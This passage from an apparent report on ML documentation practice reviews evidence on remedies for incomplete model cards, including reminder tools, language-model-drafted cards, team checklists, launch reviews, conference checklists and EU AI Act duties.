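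The researchers randomly assigned 16 experienced notebook users to work with or without DocML, and told everyone about model cards beforehand. Participants received a notebook and an incomplete model card that contradicted the notebook in three places. They spent about 20 minutes choosing between two models and completing the card, then another 20 building a new model and updating the card.

| Result | With DocML (8 people) | Without DocML (8 people) |
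|---|---|---|
| Wrote about ethics | 3 | 0 |
| Kept the card and notebook consistent in the first task | 6 | 2 |
| Planted errors corrected, out of 24 | 9 | 10 |

The ethics result is weaker than it looks. A technical fault kept DocML from one of the three people who wrote about ethics until the end of the second task, so that person may have done so without its help. Even without the fault, the result could be due to chance. If the same three people would have written about ethics in either group, random assignment would have put them all in the DocML group one time in ten. Two of them wrote only that the model used race and ethnicity, while the third considered how the model might affect two particular groups of people.

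The eight people without DocML had all just learned about model cards, but none wrote about ethics, so hearing about the form once was evidently not enough to change what they wrote an hour later. Six of the eight people in the DocML group read the section explanations as they worked.

DocML reduced the work of finding code and keeping two sets of notes consistent, but people using it corrected no more errors than people without it. The study does not report how much time the tool saved. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that a one-hour session cannot show how reminders work over time. Data scientists may well start to ignore the list of empty sections after seeing it many times.

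### Cards drafted by language models

Language models allow a more direct test of the effort explanation because they can write the whole card. *Unlocking Model Insights* (2023) tested early language models on 20 general questions about machine-learning models and found that their answers were poor.

A year later, *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) reported much better results with a system called CardGen. It divides a model card into 31 questions and searches the model's research paper and GitHub description for relevant passages. A language model then answers each question from those passages. People compared the human-written cards for 50 models with versions written by seven language models. This table omits three of the seven language models and two of the measures.

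| Average score | Human-written | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 1.92 | 7.28 | 5.99 | 5.24 | 4.76 |
| Accuracy | 6.66 | 6.56 | 6.04 | 4.51 | 3.61 |
| Understandability | 2.49 | 7.11 | 6.21 | 4.99 | 4.80 |

The scores are almost certainly average ranks, with 8 as the best, because the scores of all eight versions add up to 36 on each measure, the sum of the numbers from 1 to 8. The human-written cards ranked lowest for completeness and highest, by a very small margin, for accuracy. Ranks do not show how many statements were wrong, and a short card has less room for mistakes.

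A tool that saves the writer time can take up more of every reader's time. The generated cards typically ran to more than 4,000 words, which take about 17 minutes to read. The impatient analyst in Crisan and colleagues' study would have spent far less time than that.

*MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models on 2,541 cases. Each model read only a research paper, and the researchers compared its output with a reference card that also drew on the project's GitHub and Hugging Face pages. The best model left out 21% of the fields in model cards and 30% of those in dataset cards. Giving it all the sources barely changed the quality of its cards, so the researchers attribute the omissions to its difficulty in finding facts scattered through long documents. The same model had selected the evidence for the reference cards, which may have raised its score.

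Across the ten models, the cards usually covered technical details and performance but were missing more than half of the expected fields on ethics and maintenance, which people also often leave blank.

Toma and colleagues ran a similar test with a system called MCGenie. They removed the cards from 48 popular Hugging Face models and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write new ones from the remaining files and the research paper, if there was one. By their count, 26 of the 48 new cards had no errors, and the other 22 had errors in one to three sections. About 60% of the errors were facts that did not match the source, such as the wrong size for a dataset, and about 23% were invented information. They used language models to judge the cards, and one of the two main judges was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had also written them.

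The blanks that remained are more useful for separating the explanations than the errors are.

| Section | Blank in the human-written cards, out of 48 | Blank in the generated cards, out of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| How the team prepared the training data | 20 | 7 |
| How the team prepared the test data | 36 | 20 |
| Ethical considerations | 13 | 15 |
| Results for combinations of groups | 44 | 41 |

The software filled many of the gaps about data preparation, so those facts were probably in the files and the original writers had not bothered to copy them out, which fits the effort explanation. It added almost no results for combinations of groups, such as older women, probably because most developers had never run those tests. For 26 models with a research paper, the researchers also withheld the paper from the software. The section on combinations of groups was then blank in all 26 cards, and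 the ethics section was blank in 18.

The best language models of late 2026 would probably make fewer errors and omissions, but they still could not report a test that nobody had run. A model working as an agent could run some tests itself if it had suitable data. The 48 models had unusually good documentation, since the researchers chose only those whose cards had at least 1,000 words. For a typical model on Hugging Face, the software would have less documentation to draw on.

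These three tests measured the quality of the text, not how much time a developer would save. The developer still has to check every section of the draft, because any of them could be wrong. If each of a card's 34 sections and subsections took three minutes to check, the total would be 102 minutes. The Hugging Face employee who wrote cards for the download experiment took 40 minutes per card, though those cards were shorter. Automated drafting would save much more time for something like the old IBM model, where one fact took hours to find, provided that the fact was in a file the software could read.

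### Whether a drafted card still makes anyone think

Gebru and colleagues opposed automating datasheets because the writer is supposed to learn something by answering the questions. A second experiment by Toma and colleagues suggests what automation could produce in place of that thinking. They told a language model to rearrange 48 existing cards into a standard template without adding anything. It added or misread something in about 10% of the sections overall, but in 31% of those on intended users and 31% of those on ethics. It pasted the template's description of the ethics section into ten cards. In another, it added broad claims about safety practices that the developer had never made.

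Toma and colleagues consider these additions low-risk because they are vague and easy to spot. That is reasonable for someone checking a draft against the original, but a reader who sees only the finished card would be better off with a blank, which shows that nobody answered the question.

Readers may not notice that software wrote the text. *Evaluating the Performance of LLMs in Drafting NIH Data Management Plans* (2026) studied a similar form, in which medical researchers explain how they will store and share data. Evaluators often thought people had written GPT's plans, and thought a machine had written about a third of the human-written ones. A bank's risk staff would probably find it just as hard to tell whether anyone had thought about a paragraph on fairness.

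But copied text was common before anyone used these systems. In *RiskRAG*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) examined 450,000 Hugging Face cards from July 2024 and found that 14% mentioned risks. Of those, 96% had text identical to that in a set of just 2,672 cards. Some of this copying is sensible, since a fine-tuned model may inherit the risks of the model it was built from.

Their system, RiskRAG, also reuses existing text, but selects it for each model. It searches the 2,672 cards and 649 reports of real incidents for relevant risks, sorts them by use and suggests ways to reduce them. In a study of 50 developers who had to argue for using a model in hiring, 74% preferred the RiskRAG report to an ordinary card. In a second study, 115 developers, designers and media professionals chose between two models, and the reports led to more careful choices. The participants were acting as readers,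 so automation may have increased *B* in these studies, but neither study shows whether a developer given a ready-made list of risks thinks any harder about the model.

In *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (2026), people checked software requirements (written descriptions of what a program must do) for faults. Help from a language model saved no time and made the inspections worse, and people's impression of its benefits did not match the results. The paper warns especially about novices. Correcting a drafted ethics section is a similar task, although developers know their own model better than an inspector knows somebody else's requirements.

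Practitioners may not need to write every answer themselves, because most of the thinking about ethics in Nunes and colleagues' study happened while people talked through the questions. A company could let software fill in the licence, architecture and data preparation, and have people discuss the questions about harm. Language models can also prompt thought rather than replace it, as they did when they wrote Nahar and colleagues' stories.

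A fair test would give some developers a blank ethics section and others a draft to correct, then count the real problems each group found in its model. Comparing the finished text would not be enough, because the group with the draft would start with text already written.

### Adapting the questions to the project

Deciding which questions a form should include is another source of reflection, and software that fills in a standard form leaves it out. Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, studied that work in hour-long interviews with 13 practitioners from seven organisations. They asked participants to adapt the 2020 fairness checklist to a project of their own and to sketch how their team would use it. All four researchers worked at Microsoft at the time, and three had helped to design the checklist. Only three participants had used it before, so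 many of the answers were predictions.

Participants first had to decide which items to keep. One participant in healthcare would add rules on patient privacy, and described a half-day meeting at the start of a project to discuss the list. Others wanted to skip stages or regroup the items by theme. Participants usually expected the product or project manager to lead this work with help from data scientists, and a few would also bring in experts such as nurses.

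Practitioners then had to fit the checklist into existing procedures. One participant wanted to add fairness questions to the privacy review because coworkers were already tired of reviews. This would save a meeting, but Madaio and colleagues warn that fairness could get too little attention in a privacy review. Some companies' project-management software also made it hard to add a checklist.

Turning an item into a task was harder still. One item is to consider who will gain or lose power because of a system. A participant loved the question but expected teammates to reply, "Well, what do I do about that?" For the loan model, a manager might tell the team to compare refusal rates by region and consult the branch staff who deal with complaints. Someone has to come up with such tasks, and most data scientists were not trained to do that.

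All this raises *c* before anyone has answered a question. A one-hour meeting of six people takes six working hours, about as long as the quickest FactSheet draft in Piorkowski and colleagues' study. But participants also thought much of the benefit came from doing this work. One said that people who had gone through a template a few times began to notice fairness problems without it. Another found that a discussion at the start prevented later arguments, for example over why a model included race, because the team could refer back to what it had agreed.

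If the participants are right, a company that minimizes the effort of completing a checklist would lose some of the checklist's value. However, the study recorded only what participants believed and did not measure whether their systems became fairer.

Participants also disagreed about who should own the process. One said "we don't have a clear owner of this", and another wanted a trained adviser with the authority to approve the answers or stop a project. A third worried that if a compliance officer made every project use the checklist, "people just do it as busywork". That participant preferred to give data scientists a way to start a conversation with decision-makers, but admitted that this only works if the decision-makers take part in good faith.

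### Launch reviews and conference checklists

An employer that requires a form before launch can be fairly sure of getting one. Whether it gets a careful one depends on how likely a reviewer is to reject a thin one. Take the earlier figures of 36 hours for a careful form and 2 hours for a thin one. At $100 an hour, the careful form costs $3,400 more. If a rejected form delays the launch at a cost of $20,000, the team saves money by being careful only when the reviewer catches thin forms at least

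$3,400 ÷ $20,000 = 17%

of the time. The cost of the delay is invented, but a reviewer who only checks that the file exists catches none of them, however severe the penalty.

The evidence for launch reviews is mostly practitioners' accounts, such as those from Chang and Custis's interviewees, who described forcing functions. These accounts make it plausible that reviews increase completion, but they do not compare the quality of documents written before and after a company introduced a review.

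Academic conferences provide better figures because thousands of authors complete the same checklist. *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) analysed 10,405 responses to a checklist that language-technology conferences introduced in 2020. The checklist asked authors whether their paper included the details needed to repeat the work. After it was introduced, papers reported more about the computing resources they used, their settings and their results on validation data. Papers with more "yes" answers were also more likely to be accepted.

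This fits the incentive explanation, since authors badly want acceptance and know that somebody will read the paper. But good papers may simply merit more "yes" answers, and authors gave the answers themselves. Even with the checklist, authors said they would release their code for only 46% of submissions. Most items concern facts that authors already have, such as the settings they used, so the result is little evidence of whether an obligation can get developers to measure bias.

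### What European law requires

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires companies to document high-risk AI systems even if they see no value in doing so. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, so the bank in the earlier examples would have to document its loan model before using it, keep the document up to date and store it for ten years. The required contents resemble those of a model card and datasheet combined. They include the system's purpose, the origin and preparation of the training data, the test results, accuracy for the specific groups the bank will use the system on, and foreseeable risks of discrimination.

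Developers of general-purpose models have three documentation duties:

- keep a technical file for regulators, covering training, testing, data sources and energy use;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do;
- publish a summary of the training data.

Open-source developers are exempt from the first two duties unless their model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Many people who leave cards blank on Hugging Face therefore have no new duty to fill them in.

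The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone them. The dates in the table follow that agreement.

| Who must document | From |
|---|---|
| Developers of general-purpose models released since August 2, 2025 | August 2, 2025; the European Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2, 2026 |
| Developers of general-purpose models released before then | August 2, 2027 |
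| Providers of high-risk systems for uses such as credit and hiring | December 2, 2027 |
| Providers of high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |

A high-risk system already in use when the documentation requirement takes effect is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. An old loan model whose builder has left, the type that takes the most work to document, could therefore stay undocumented for years.

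Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of a €15 million fine has an expected cost of €15,000, several times the cost of a 36-hour FactSheet. That risk should be enough to make providers write a document, but they have less incentive to write a good one, because for credit and most other listed uses they assess their own compliance. Authorities can ask for the document later, but no outside body has to read it before launch.

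The technical file lets a company that is afraid to publish its data sources or energy use disclose them to a regulator in confidence, but developers, customers and researchers won't see this information. Reminders and drafting tools don't address the company's fear of publishing.

There is little evidence yet on whether the Act improves documentation. Blankvoort and colleagues counted the public training-data summaries before enforcement began, so a new count would be a fairer test. For high-risk systems, researchers must wait until at least the end of 2027, and may then need a regulator's help to see the files.

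### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Cause it addresses | Best evidence | Limit of that evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform label and lessons | Not knowing what to write | Bhat and colleagues: Hugging Face cards were no fuller than documents without the label | Not an experiment; checked only whether a topic appeared |
| Reminders during development | Overlooking a question | Bhat and colleagues: 3 of 8 people wrote about ethics with DocML, 0 of 8 without | Very small; one of the three had the tool only at the end |
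| Drafts by a language model | Effort of finding and writing facts | Toma and colleagues: 26 of 48 cards had no errors, with fewer blanks on data preparation | Language models judged the cards; no measure of time saved; ethics blanks remained |
| Adapting a checklist as a team | Questions that seem irrelevant | Madaio and colleagues: participants said it made teams more aware of fairness | 13 people, most of whom had not used the checklist |
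| Launch reviews | Lack of reward | Chang and Custis: practitioners' accounts of getting forms completed | No comparison of quality before and after |
| Conference checklists | Lack of reward; forgetting | Magnusson and colleagues: authors reported more details afterwards | Authors' own answers, mostly about facts they already had |
| Law | Lack of reward; fear of publishing | The EU AI Act provides for large fines and confidential files | Too early to judge quality |
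| Specialist help and better tests | Not knowing how to measure harm | Tang and colleagues: a company's ethics team helped write a fuller section on bias | A few cases, with no control group |
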